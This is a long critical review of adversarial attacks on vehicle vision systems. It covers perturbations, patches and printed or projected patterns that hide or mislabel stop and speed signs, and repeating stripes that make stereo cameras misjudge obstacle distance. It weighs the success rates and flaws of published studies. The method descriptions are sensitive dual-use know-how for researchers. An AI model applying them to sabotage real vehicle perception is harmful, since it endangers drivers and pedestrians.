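Adversarial attacks can reduce the accuracy of convolutional detectors almost to zero. Chow and colleagues ran ten-step untargeted attacks with a maximum perturbation of 8/255 on the entire PASCAL VOC test set. YOLOv3's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 83.43 to 0.56, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 67.37 to 2.64. On COCO, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 54.16 to 3.52. Each attack on YOLOv3 took about a second per image.

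Nguyen and colleagues later rewrote this attack for a different software library and ran it on 5,000 COCO photographs, again with ten steps but a slightly looser limit of 10/255. This time YOLOv3's score fell from 52.8 to 21.7 points. They warn that their version may not match the original, and the trained weights may have differed too. A detector that keeps much of its score may simply have faced a weak attack. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, blame a lack of standardised evaluation for the slow progress in defending detectors.

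### Seven road signs and some larger tests

General claims that sign detectors are easy to fool often rest on narrow studies. For example, in *Adversarial Attack on YOLOv5 for Traffic and Road Sign Detection*, Jain (2023) trained YOLOv5 on 10,000 images covering 29 classes of signs and signals, then tried seven well-known attacks, including one-step and repeated gradient methods, a universal perturbation meant to work on any image, and an attack that changes a single pixel.

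The results table contains one image per attack. After four of the attacks, the detector found nothing, including in an image where it had previously detected a stop sign with 90 percent confidence. After the other three, it gave a wrong label with 75 to 88 percent confidence. It labelled a 20 km/h limit and a 30 km/h limit as 50 mph, and a "keep right" sign as a stop sign. The abstract states that error rates rise with the size of the perturbation, but the paper reports no error rate for any size.

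Seven examples prove that such failures exist, but they are almost useless for estimating how common the failures are. Even if Jain had picked the images at random, seven successes in seven attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Jain reports a single attempt for each attack and does not explain how the images were chosen, so they may be only the ones that worked. Jain also does not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. This comparison matters most for the traffic signal, which the detector identified with only 60 percent confidence before the attack.

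The abstract's claim about size is nevertheless correct, as results from Nazeri and colleagues show. They tested DETR on 1,871 images from KITTI, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. A one-step attack reduced its score from 37.8 to 32.4 mAP with a perturbation of about 8/255, to 16.2 at 13/255 and to 8.6 at 26/255. A ten-step attack limited to 10/255 reduced the score to 4.4. KITTI's labels cover road users rather than signs, so these results support the general pattern but don't provide a figure for road signs.

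Research on sign classifiers has relied heavily on a few networks, such as LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after the American and German sign collections on which they were first trained. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) questioned this choice of targets in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. They trained three of these standard networks and five general-purpose ones on both collections. All eight classified at least 96 percent of the unaltered test images correctly.

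The researchers then tried to make each network read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45, using either obvious patterns or faint ones resembling dirt and graffiti. With the faint patterns, the standard network CNN-STN gave the wrong label with 89 percent confidence, and three general-purpose networks gave it with 31 to 47 percent confidence. Pavlitska and colleagues describe two others, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, as resistant to both kinds of pattern. They conclude that the usual test networks are much easier to fool than general-purpose ones, which would mean that many published success rates are too high to apply to sign classifiers in general.

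This study covers a broader range of models than Jain's, but hardly a broader range of images. It used the full test sets only to measure ordinary accuracy, and ran the digital attacks on individual pictures of a stop sign and a 30 km/h sign. The results are good evidence that networks with nearly identical accuracy can differ greatly under attack, but weaker evidence for ranking those networks by robustness. The attacks also differed between networks only in their gradients, and a network that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another.

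### When a "missed" pedestrian is still detected

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that mAP and the usual attack success rates both exaggerate the danger to pedestrians. If so, larger test sets would not correct the error.

In one set of photographs, people carry an adversarial patch. The detector's mAP is almost zero, even though it puts at least one box on every person. In some photographs, the patch makes the detector draw several small boxes instead of one large one. In others, a single box covers only the upper body.

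Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, and the detector draws one box around the top 140 pixels and another around the bottom 140. Each has an IoU of 0.47 with the correct box, just under the usual requirement of 0.5. The scoring program counts one missed pedestrian and two false alarms, so precision and recall are both zero, although the detector reported a person twice in the right place. Cao and colleagues expect that a car would brake for such boxes.

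One paper proposes a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate. An attack hides a pedestrian only if no predicted box touches the correct one, and it succeeds on an image if it hides at least one pedestrian. The paper's own patch, optimised with this measure in mind, reached at most 52 percent on detectors other than the one used to make it.

The criticism of mAP is sound, but the replacement also has faults. In a crowd, a box around one pedestrian may touch the correct box of a neighbour whom the detector has missed, and the measure then counts the neighbour as detected. A partial box can also be harmful. A system that estimates distance from a person's apparent height would place a pedestrian 20 metres away at about 43 metres if the box were 140 pixels tall instead of 300. Whether the car brakes in time then depends on its other sensors and planning software, which image tests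 leave out.

The problem distorts published results more for some detectors than for others. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, made a separate patch for each of eleven models and pasted it digitally onto photographs of people. They recorded whether each failed detection left no box, a box on the patch or a box somewhere else, including boxes that covered too little of the person. For YOLO11s, a convolutional detector, the patch succeeded on 78.3 percent of images, and 72.8 percent had no box, so Cao and colleagues' objection hardly affects the result. For the smaller version of Grounding DINO, a transformer-based detector that finds objects from a text description, the patch succeeded on 62.1 percent of street scenes, but only 8.8 percent had no box.

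Patches also hide part of the object beneath them, which can itself affect detection. Liang and colleagues first covered the same area with a plain grey square and counted only images in which the model still found the person. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included similar controls in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. On COCO, YOLOv5 scored 58.9 mAP with grey patches, 60.1 with random noise and 53.8 with white patches, compared with 23.6 with the adversarial pattern. Most of the damage therefore came from the pattern. Studies without such a control cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the object.

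Papers also define success rates differently. Chow and colleagues score a hiding attack separately for each object, but they count an appearing attack as successful on an image if the detector reports at least one more object than before. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because of such differences.

### Attacking a detector through a copy

All the largest effects so far come from white-box attacks, because computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without them has to rely on transferring attacks from another model or searching by trial and error.

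How well perturbations transfer between detectors varies widely and is hard to predict. In Chow and colleagues' tests, perturbations made for Faster R-CNN reduced the score of SSD300, a one-stage detector, only from 76.11 to 75.80 mAP, although the two share the same feature extractor. Perturbations made for SSD512, a higher-resolution version of SSD300, reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 67.37 to 35.98 mAP.

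Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD, an attack designed to transfer between models, to make attacks for each of seven detectors, then tested them on all seven. Each detector lost between 8 and 43 percent of its mAP under the attack made for it, and an average of between 4 and 11 percent under the attacks made for the others. A version of YOLOv3 with a small feature extractor lost the most under its own attack and the least, on average, under the others. White-box results are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will resist an attacker who has no access to the model.

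An attacker can do better by computing one perturbation against several models at once. When Nguyen and colleagues combined four detectors, a version of Faster R-CNN outside the group lost 23 percent of its mAP, compared with 15 percent when they combined two. Random noise of the same size reduced its mAP by 5 percent, so a small part of the loss was not specific to the attack. A large version of Grounding DINO, a much newer design, lost 6 percent under attack and 2.5 percent with noise alone.

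Detection scores fell most for small objects. The same Faster R-CNN lost 33 percent of its score on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 21 percent on large ones. This matters on roads because a car has to detect objects early, while they are still far away and look small. A sign 75 centimetres wide is only about 15 pixels wide at 50 metres in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

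Patches also transfer unevenly between detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that a patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded in 87 percent of attempts against the older YOLOv2. Patches made for YOLO models succeeded in only 4 to 30 percent of attempts against Faster R-CNN and 16 to 62 percent against a detection transformer. Patches made for the transformer succeeded in about 74 percent of attempts against YOLO models. The paper attributes these gaps to differences in the detectors' output stages and training objectives. This explanation is plausible, but the transfer rates alone do not test it.

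*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that requires only the detector's scores, not a copy of the detector. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially reduced those by YOLOS, a transformer. The attacker must still be able to query the detector repeatedly and read its scores, and a car's perception software normally allows outsiders to do neither.

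### Detection transformers fail too

The newest automated vehicles are moving away from purely convolutional detectors, so it matters whether other detectors are also vulnerable. For a while the evidence suggested that transformers might be safer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack made specifically for DETR, a transformer detector, reduced its score by only 8 percent, the smallest loss among the seven detectors.

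That result was due more to the attack than to the detector. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) reduced DETR-R50's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97 on 5,000 COCO photographs. They used ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, a tighter limit than in the earlier test. Random noise within the same limit reduced mAP only to 39.9.

The attack targets the transformer's attention mechanism. For each position in the image, the network scores every position it might draw on. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. With four positions and scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, so nearly all the information comes from the first. In its simplest form, the attack adjusts the pixels to push all the scores towards zero. The weights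 then approach 0.25 each, so each position receives a nearly equal average of the whole image.

The attack scrambles the scores at every position inside a detected object, without using the detector's final output. Three other ways of scrambling the scores, such as reversing their order, also left DETR below 3 mAP.

DETR-R50's vulnerability probably does not come from its backbone, the convolutional network that extracts its features, even though the perturbation has to pass through the backbone before reaching the attention layers. The evidence is Jayasundara and colleagues' tests on DINO, a later detection transformer that accepts different backbones. Every attack in the table used ten steps at 8/255. Scores are not comparable between detectors, because the test sets and overlap requirements differ, so each should be compared with the same detector's score before the attack.

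| Detector | Backbone | mAP before | mAP after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Convolutional | 83.4 | 0.6 | Chow and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN | Convolutional | 67.4 | 2.6 | Chow and colleagues |
| DETR-R50 | Convolutional | 42.1 | 1.0 | Jayasundara and colleagues |
| DINO with ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 49.2 | 4.2 | Jayasundara and colleagues |
| DINO with ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 55.4 | 4.0 | Jayasundara and colleagues |
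| DINO with Swin-L | Transformer | 56.8 | 4.7 | Jayasundara and colleagues |
| DINO with EVA | Transformer | 62.1 | 11.6 | Jayasundara and colleagues |

Under attack, DINO kept 7 to 9 percent of its score with either convolutional backbone and 8 percent with the Swin-L transformer, so replacing convolution made no visible difference. A variant of the attack better suited to DINO cut the Swin-L version's score further, to 1.44. EVA kept 19 percent, but it has over a billion parameters, more than four times as many as any other model in the comparison, so its size or training may explain why it kept more.

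The history of attacks on DETR shows that early signs of robustness can be misleading. Attacks designed for other models mostly left it with 12.7 to 28.6 mAP, even with twice the permitted change. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack designed for transformers that reduced DETR's mAP to 4.1. A year later, the same detector scored below 1 under attack.

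Perturbations also transfer between the two designs. Nazeri and colleagues made them for versions of DETR and tested them on Faster R-CNN. They report that Faster R-CNN lost 51 to 71 percent as many points of accuracy as DETR on COCO, and 72 to 106 percent as many on KITTI. They call this limited transfer, which seems to understate the KITTI results. But comparing points lost is misleading on KITTI, because Faster R-CNN started from a much higher score there. In the case with 106 percent, DETR lost 17.6 of its 35.2 points, or half, while Faster R-CNN lost about 18.6 of 55.3, or a third.

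*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional detectors also fooled transformer-based classifiers. It does not compare the patches with random patterns, so some of the errors may have come from covering part of the picture.

Liang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of patches. Success rates ranged from 18 to 78 percent for six detectors, and from 9 to 58 percent for five compact vision-language models, which locate objects in response to a written request. The most vulnerable detector, YOLO11s, and the least vulnerable, YOLO-World, were both convolutional. On ordinary photographs, the rate was 62 percent for RT-DETRv2, a transformer, and 65 percent for the newer YOLO26s. On street scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles, it was 80 percent for RT-DETRv2 and 39 percent for YOLO26s. Rates differed more within each family than between the two, so whether a car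 uses a transformer is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. All these patches were placed on the person, so the comparison does not show whether a transformer is more sensitive than a convolutional network to a pattern elsewhere in the scene.

### What access to the pixels assumes

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, distinguish attacks that edit an image's pixels from physically realisable attacks, which must still work after a camera captures them. To edit pixels in a car, an attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the detector, for instance by taking over the vehicle's computer. An attacker with that much control would have little need for a subtle perturbation, because they could replace the whole image or interfere with the brakes.

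The attacker would also have to work quickly. Chow and colleagues measured about one second per image to compute a perturbation for YOLOv3, in which time a camera running at 30 frames per second would record 30 frames. Faster hardware would shorten the delay. A universal perturbation, computed once in advance, would remove it, but Nguyen and colleagues note that perturbations made for a single image are generally more effective.

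Digital patches are closer to an attack someone could carry out on a street, because they change only one region of the image and use colours that a printer can roughly reproduce. Liang and colleagues call their patches physical on these grounds but never printed them. Their training simulated rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10 percent, which are narrow ranges for an object outdoors.

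Small technical changes to an image can weaken a perturbation. Chow and colleagues made one for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels and then shrank the images to 352 by 352. The detector's mAP rose from 0.56 to 25.26, still far below its normal 82.71. A lens, a sensor and image compression alter pixels less regularly than resizing does, and a perturbation of 8/255 is already very faint.

A result such as 0.97 mAP refutes a claim that a detector withstands every change of up to 8/255. Like the theorems, it doesn't give a failure rate on the road, because each photograph is attacked separately, with no earlier frames for a car's software to use.

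## Experiments with printed and projected patterns on research models

An attacker who prints a pattern and sticks it on a sign does not control the pixels the detector receives, because distance, viewing angle, light, the printer and the camera all alter the pattern. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether any printed pattern could fool a detector under these conditions. Within about a year three groups had made patterns that did, and researchers turned to debating how far away such patterns work, on which detectors and how often.

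### What happens to a pattern on its way to the detector

A stop sign 75 centimetres wide, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 150 pixels wide in the image at 5 metres and 30 pixels wide at 25 metres. A detail one centimetre across covers two pixels at 5 metres but less than half a pixel at 25 metres, where the sensor blends it with its surroundings. Fine detail is therefore useless at long range. Viewing the sign from 60 degrees to one side also halves its apparent width.

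Motion blur is worst at close range. A car at 30 km/h moves about 8 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If a sign stands 3 metres to one side of the camera's path, its image shifts by about one pixel in that time at a distance of 15 metres, but by ten pixels at 5 metres.

Printers cannot produce every colour a screen can, and they shift some of those they do produce. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list these errors among the obstacles to a physical attack, along with changing light, dirt on the sign or lens, and backgrounds the attacker cannot control. They also point out that a camera may not register a very faint change. A printed attack therefore usually needs much larger colour changes than a perturbation limited to 8/255 allows.

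### Optimising over random transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a general remedy, expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of changes that the pattern is likely to undergo and searches for the pattern that works best on average across that range:

$$\max_{x'}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

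Here $x$ is the original surface and $x'$ the altered one. The transformation $t$ is drawn at random from the chosen range $T$ and might, for example, rotate the surface by 20 degrees, halve its size and dim the light slightly. $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label $y^*$ after that transformation. The second term limits the visible difference $d$ between $x$ and $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that limit.

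In a hiding attack, the attacker tries to give the real object a low average score. Suppose an attacker simulates five views of a stop sign and compares two patterns. The first lowers the sign's score to 0.05 in one view but leaves it at 0.85 in the other four. The second lowers it to 0.20 in all five. An attacker who considered only the first view would choose the first pattern. An attacker using expectation over transformation would average the scores over all five views and choose the second, because its average is 0.20 and the first pattern's is 0.69. With a detection threshold of 0.3, the second pattern hides the sign in all five views, compared with one view for the first.

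The program draws a new random batch of views at each step because it cannot average over every possible view. It then calculates the average gradient over the batch and adjusts the pattern a little.

Athalye and colleagues tried the method on Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier of photographs. They altered 1,000 images to make the network give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, and it gave that label in an average of 96.4 percent of random transformations. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4 percent. They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network classified a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and classified it correctly in 2. It classified a baseball as espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

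A wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible alteration. The method also prepares a pattern only for conditions the attacker simulated. If $T$ contains no headlight glare, the calculation does not favour patterns that work under glare.

### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois published "No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles". They printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors and found that the patterns barely affected a detector. They suspected that changes in scale and angle disrupted the patterns, a problem that expectation over transformation addresses.

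Later that month Eykholt and colleagues released the first version of their own study, which introduced an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It averages over transformations too, but draws partly on real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles, because its designers thought simulation alone would miss some physical effects. It also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce and confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, so that the result can pass for graffiti.

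RP2 was tested on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two small sign classifiers that later proved easier to fool than general-purpose networks. In stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. LISA-CNN classified a stop sign covered by a full-size poster as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs. Black and white stickers caused the same error in all 15 photographs with one design and in 10 with another. The five photographs in which the second design failed to cause the error were all taken within about 3 metres of the sign. GTSRB-CNN classified a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of 15 photographs.

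In drive-by tests, a car approached the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h, and researchers classified every tenth frame of the video. The poster worked on LISA-CNN in all of those frames, and the stickers worked in 84.8 percent. The stickers worked on GTSRB-CNN in 87.5 percent of frames.

However, the researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand before classifying it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) mainly criticised this step in their October reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 photographs and videos. Both detectors found the sign in every photograph, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues gave no frame counts because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

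Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a classifier was a poor stand-in for a detector. Cropping each sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle. A detector has to place its own box around the sign and rarely does so exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly each time. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes.

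Eykholt and colleagues' own check partly supports the objection, since careful cropping had helped the attack produce the intended label far more than it had helped cause errors in general. When they cropped the frames semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the intended speed limit in an average of 70 percent of attempts on LISA-CNN and 60 percent on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90 and 100 percent of attempts, respectively.

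The experiment in the October reply in effect tested whether patterns transfer between models. RP2 had computed its patterns against two small classifiers, so their failure on YOLO does not show what a pattern computed against YOLO would do. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) presents altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN fails to detect. The patterns had to be extreme. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues object that one of these signs blended into its background so well that people would have trouble seeing it too.

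Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to YOLOv2. That detector outputs five candidate boxes in each of 361 grid cells, or 1,805 boxes in all. The new version lowers the highest stop-sign score among them:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{s,\,b}\; P_{s,b}\big(\text{stop sign} \mid t(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $s$ the grid cell and $b$ the box. The full formula also contains terms for smoothness and printable colours. Early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, where other grid cells detect it. The group therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They also made the patterns smoother, because pixelated ones worked less well from a distance.

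The researchers filmed each sign from about 9 metres away until it left the camera's view. With a full poster over the sign, YOLOv2 failed to detect it in 202 of 236 frames indoors (86 percent) and 156 of 215 outdoors (73 percent). With two rectangular stickers, it failed in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85 percent) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63 percent). The study gives no comparable count for an unaltered sign, so these rates may include frames in which YOLOv2 would have missed the sign anyway.

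The same videos are weaker evidence that other detectors are vulnerable. Faster R-CNN missed the poster sign in 86 percent of indoor frames but only 40 percent of outdoor frames, and it missed the stickered sign in 19 percent of outdoor frames. These figures may overstate the attack's success, because the Faster R-CNN program that the group used has a default confidence threshold of 0.8. At that setting, a sign detected with a score of 0.75 would count as missed.

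Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN directly with a pattern that changes only the red part of a stop sign and leaves the white lettering readable. They made three strong versions, intended to make the detector report a person, a sports ball, or anything other than a stop sign. In 15 indoor photographs taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away, the detector failed to report a stop sign as its top answer in 93, 93 and 73 percent of cases respectively. It gave the intended label "person" in 87 percent and "sports ball" in 40 percent. The attack worked least well at the steepest angle, which the optimisation had not simulated.

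Outdoors, Chen and colleagues mounted a phone on a car's windscreen and drove towards the signs from about 61 metres away at 8 to 24 km/h. They put an ordinary stop sign next to each altered one, and Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in one frame of 405, labelled it a person in 190 and reported nothing in 214. In the other two drives, of 445 and 367 frames, it never recognised the altered sign. Because the ordinary sign was in the same video, distance and poor light cannot explain the misses. This makes the experiment the most convincing in the dispute, although it took place in one parking lot, with one reported drive per pattern.

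Weaker patterns were less conspicuous but much less effective. The faint version of the "person" sign caused an error in only 13 percent of the indoor photographs, compared with 93 percent for the strong one. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that sign attacks in general face the same difficulty, because the pattern must be strong enough for the camera to pick up, but strong patterns are easy to notice on a surface as plain as a road sign.

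Printed patterns can fool a detector, which Lu and colleagues had doubted, but they were right that a pattern's success against one network is weak evidence that it will fool another. Chen and colleagues tested their indoor photographs on seven other detectors. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the version meant to cause any error. The "person" version transferred better. Three detectors found a stop sign in at most 4 of its 15 photographs, while the other four found one in at least 11.

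*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a more practical objection. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of neural networks. Signs also blow over in the wind, so an automated car has to cope with missing ones. This is a strong argument against treating stickers as a unique danger, but it applies less to patterns that pass for graffiti. A missing sign is soon reported, while a sign that human drivers can still read might stay up for months.

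### Longer approaches, wider angles and night

*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the range of attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN from 12 metres, where a car may already be too close to stop for a sign, to 25 metres, and the viewing angle to 60 degrees on either side. Its hiding attack uses printed stickers that cover 20 to 25 percent of a stop sign. The stickers are optimised to disturb the responses of the detector's inner layers as well as its final output, using images of the sign against plausible backgrounds, such as streets, found on the internet.

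Using plausible backgrounds instead of random ones raised the attack's outdoor success against YOLOv3 from 31 to 53 percent of frames. The same stickers worked in 92 percent of frames indoors. Removing the sign's pole raised the outdoor rate from 53 to 77 percent. YOLOv3 evidently uses the pole and the street to detect stop signs, as Lu and colleagues had suspected of detectors in general. An attack on a loose sign in a laboratory is therefore easier than one on a sign at a junction.

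The hiding attack, which uses stickers to keep the detector from recognising a real sign, worked better from far away than from close up. Zhao and colleagues report that, averaged over four viewing angles, it succeeded in 89 percent of frames between 20 and 25 metres and 70 percent between 10 and 15 metres. Their appearing attack, a 60-centimetre poster that the detector reports as a stop sign, worked better from close up, succeeding in over 98 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres on a cloudy day. Both results occur because a nearer object covers more pixels, which helps the detector recognise a real sign despite the stickers and makes a fake one more convincing.

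In further tests filmed from a car moving at 30 km/h, the stickers hid the sign in 72 percent of frames on a straight road and 60 percent during a left turn at a crossroads. The poster produced a false stop sign in 76 and 78 percent of frames, respectively. Results were similar at 6 km/h, though this is a narrow range of speeds.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) carried out the largest of these studies, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, with more than 1,000 video clips and 100,000 frames. They trained YOLOv5 on Chinese traffic signs and had complete altered signs made from normal sign materials. Most tests used a 40 km/h speed limit sign. The optimisation also simulated blur and low resolution, two effects of in-vehicle cameras that earlier versions of expectation over transformation had left out.

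In a car travelling at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, starting 30 metres away, one altered sign went undetected in 96 percent of 824 frames. A second received some wrong label in 90 percent of 525 frames, and a third passed for a 60 km/h limit in 93 percent of 645. An appearing attack, in which a meaningless pattern was supposed to look like a limit of 5, worked in 60 percent of 630 frames. (The first two attacks also worked on a production car, as *Tests on production cars* describes.)

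Outside the sunny driving test, success rates varied widely. At night, reflected light reduced the hiding attack's success rate to below 70 percent at some angles at distances of 10 to 15 metres, and the sign meant to pass for a 60 almost never worked within 10 metres. On a cloudy day, the sign meant to cause any wrong label worked in less than 20 percent of frames at 25 to 30 metres when the camera was 30 to 45 degrees to one side. Raising the sign meant to pass for a 60 from a height of 1.5 metres to 5.5 metres increased its success rate at 25 to 30 metres from 3 to 57 percent, but sharply reduced it within 10 metres.

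| Outdoor test | Model | Distance at start | Frames | Success per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers (2017) | LISA-CNN, a classifier | 76 m | Every tenth | 85% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers (2018) | YOLOv2 | 9 m | 230 | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" sign | Faster R-CNN | 61 m | 405 | More than 99% |
| Zhao and colleagues, stickers, straight road at 30 km/h | Not specified for this test | 25 m | Not given | 72% |
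| Jia and colleagues, hidden speed limit | YOLOv5 | 30 m | 824 | 96% |

In the table, the two highest success rates against detectors come from attacks that replaced the face of the sign, and the two lowest come from stickers on a real sign. The area covered probably accounts for part of the difference. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the success rate rose to about 90 percent when stickers covered 20 percent of the sign and to about 97 percent when they covered 25 percent. The tests also differ in detector, camera and distance, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from area, but it suggests that a success rate measured with a whole printed sign is a poor estimate of the rate for a few stickers.

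Transfer to other detectors remained unpredictable. Jia and colleagues tested their hiding sign on four other detectors, and it succeeded in 71 to 98 percent of frames. The false 60 succeeded in 59 percent on Faster R-CNN, 2 percent on RetinaNet and none on CenterNet. They explain that hiding a sign only requires destroying features, whereas producing a specific false label requires imitating new ones, which is much harder and degrades more when the pattern is printed and filmed. They had trained all the detectors on the same set of sign images, which probably made transfer easier. Zhao and colleagues used detectors they had not trained, and their hiding stickers for YOLOv3 mostly worked in less than 20 percent of outdoor frames on other models.

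### Patterns made of light

A projector can put a pattern on a sign without anyone touching it and remove it as soon as the target has passed. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes one such method, Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations (SLAP), as a way to attack a self-driving car. Jia and colleagues report that SLAP's developers used a projector in indoor experiments.

The setting matters because a projector can only add light. Printed ink keeps its contrast in sunlight because the extra light falls on the whole sign, but sunlight reduces the contrast of a projected pattern. If a projector delivers 2,000 lux to a sign, the pattern is a hundred times as bright as the surrounding light on a street lit at 20 lux. It adds only 20 percent under an overcast sky of 10,000 lux and 2 percent in direct sunlight of 100,000 lux. An indoor success is therefore reasonable evidence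 about dusk and night, but weak evidence about the middle of the day. The mirror attack that made a classifier mistake a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign has the opposite limitation, because it needs sunlight.

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the scene. The survey describes a translucent sticker placed on the camera as the first attack of this kind on sign detection. The sticker stays in the same place in every image, so changing distance is not a problem, but the attacker needs physical access to each target car.

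### Errors that do not come from a learned network

All the attacks so far exploit features that a network learned in training. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked an earlier stage, the calculation of distance by a stereo camera. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. The difference in pixels, called the disparity, gives the distance:

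$$Z = \frac{f B}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $d$ the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an obstacle 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. To find the disparity, the software has to match points in the left image with points in the right one.

Repeating patterns make the match between a stereo camera's two images ambiguous. Suppose the obstacle carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, the disparity becomes 16 or 8 pixels instead of the correct 12, and the obstacle seems to be 7.5 or 15 metres away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the way stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for calibration allows much finer control over the apparent distance than this example suggests. With simple repeating patterns and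 no adversarial machine learning, they made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera.

The attack affected two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM, which compare blocks of pixels by fixed rules rather than trained weights. It also affected three deep-learning models for estimating depth and one system that combines stereo images with lidar. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework.

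Even if a CNN detector drew a perfect box around the obstacle in every frame, the car would still misjudge the distance to it. Retraining the detector or replacing it with a transformer would not correct this error. Learned depth models would not solve the problem either, because Bhupathiraju and colleagues found similar weaknesses in them. Any claim about a camera system's reliability has to account for the optics and geometry as well as the network.

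### What a success rate per frame leaves out

The sign experiments show that a printed pattern can defeat a known detector on a real road. The rates they report are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in general traffic. Most of the results are for stop signs, and Jia and colleagues concentrate on a single speed limit. Zhao and colleagues also attacked cars, computer monitors, people and traffic lights, but their published rates are for stop signs. The tests took place indoors, in sun, under cloud or at night, and none of the five studies in the table reports a trial in rain, fog or snow. No drive exceeded 32 km/h. The newest detector tested, YOLOv5, dates from 2020.

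For every attack in the table, the researchers also had full access to the model they computed it for. Chen et al. published their code, so others can repeat the calculation and try the pattern on a new detector. Zhao et al. and Jia et al. direct readers to demonstration videos, which show that an attack worked but are not enough to reproduce it.

Large frame counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. At 20 to 30 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in 3.6 to 5.4 seconds. If the camera recorded 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues' 824 frames came from only about five to eight approaches. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent trials. With so few approaches, the true success rate is about as uncertain as it was with Jain's seven images.

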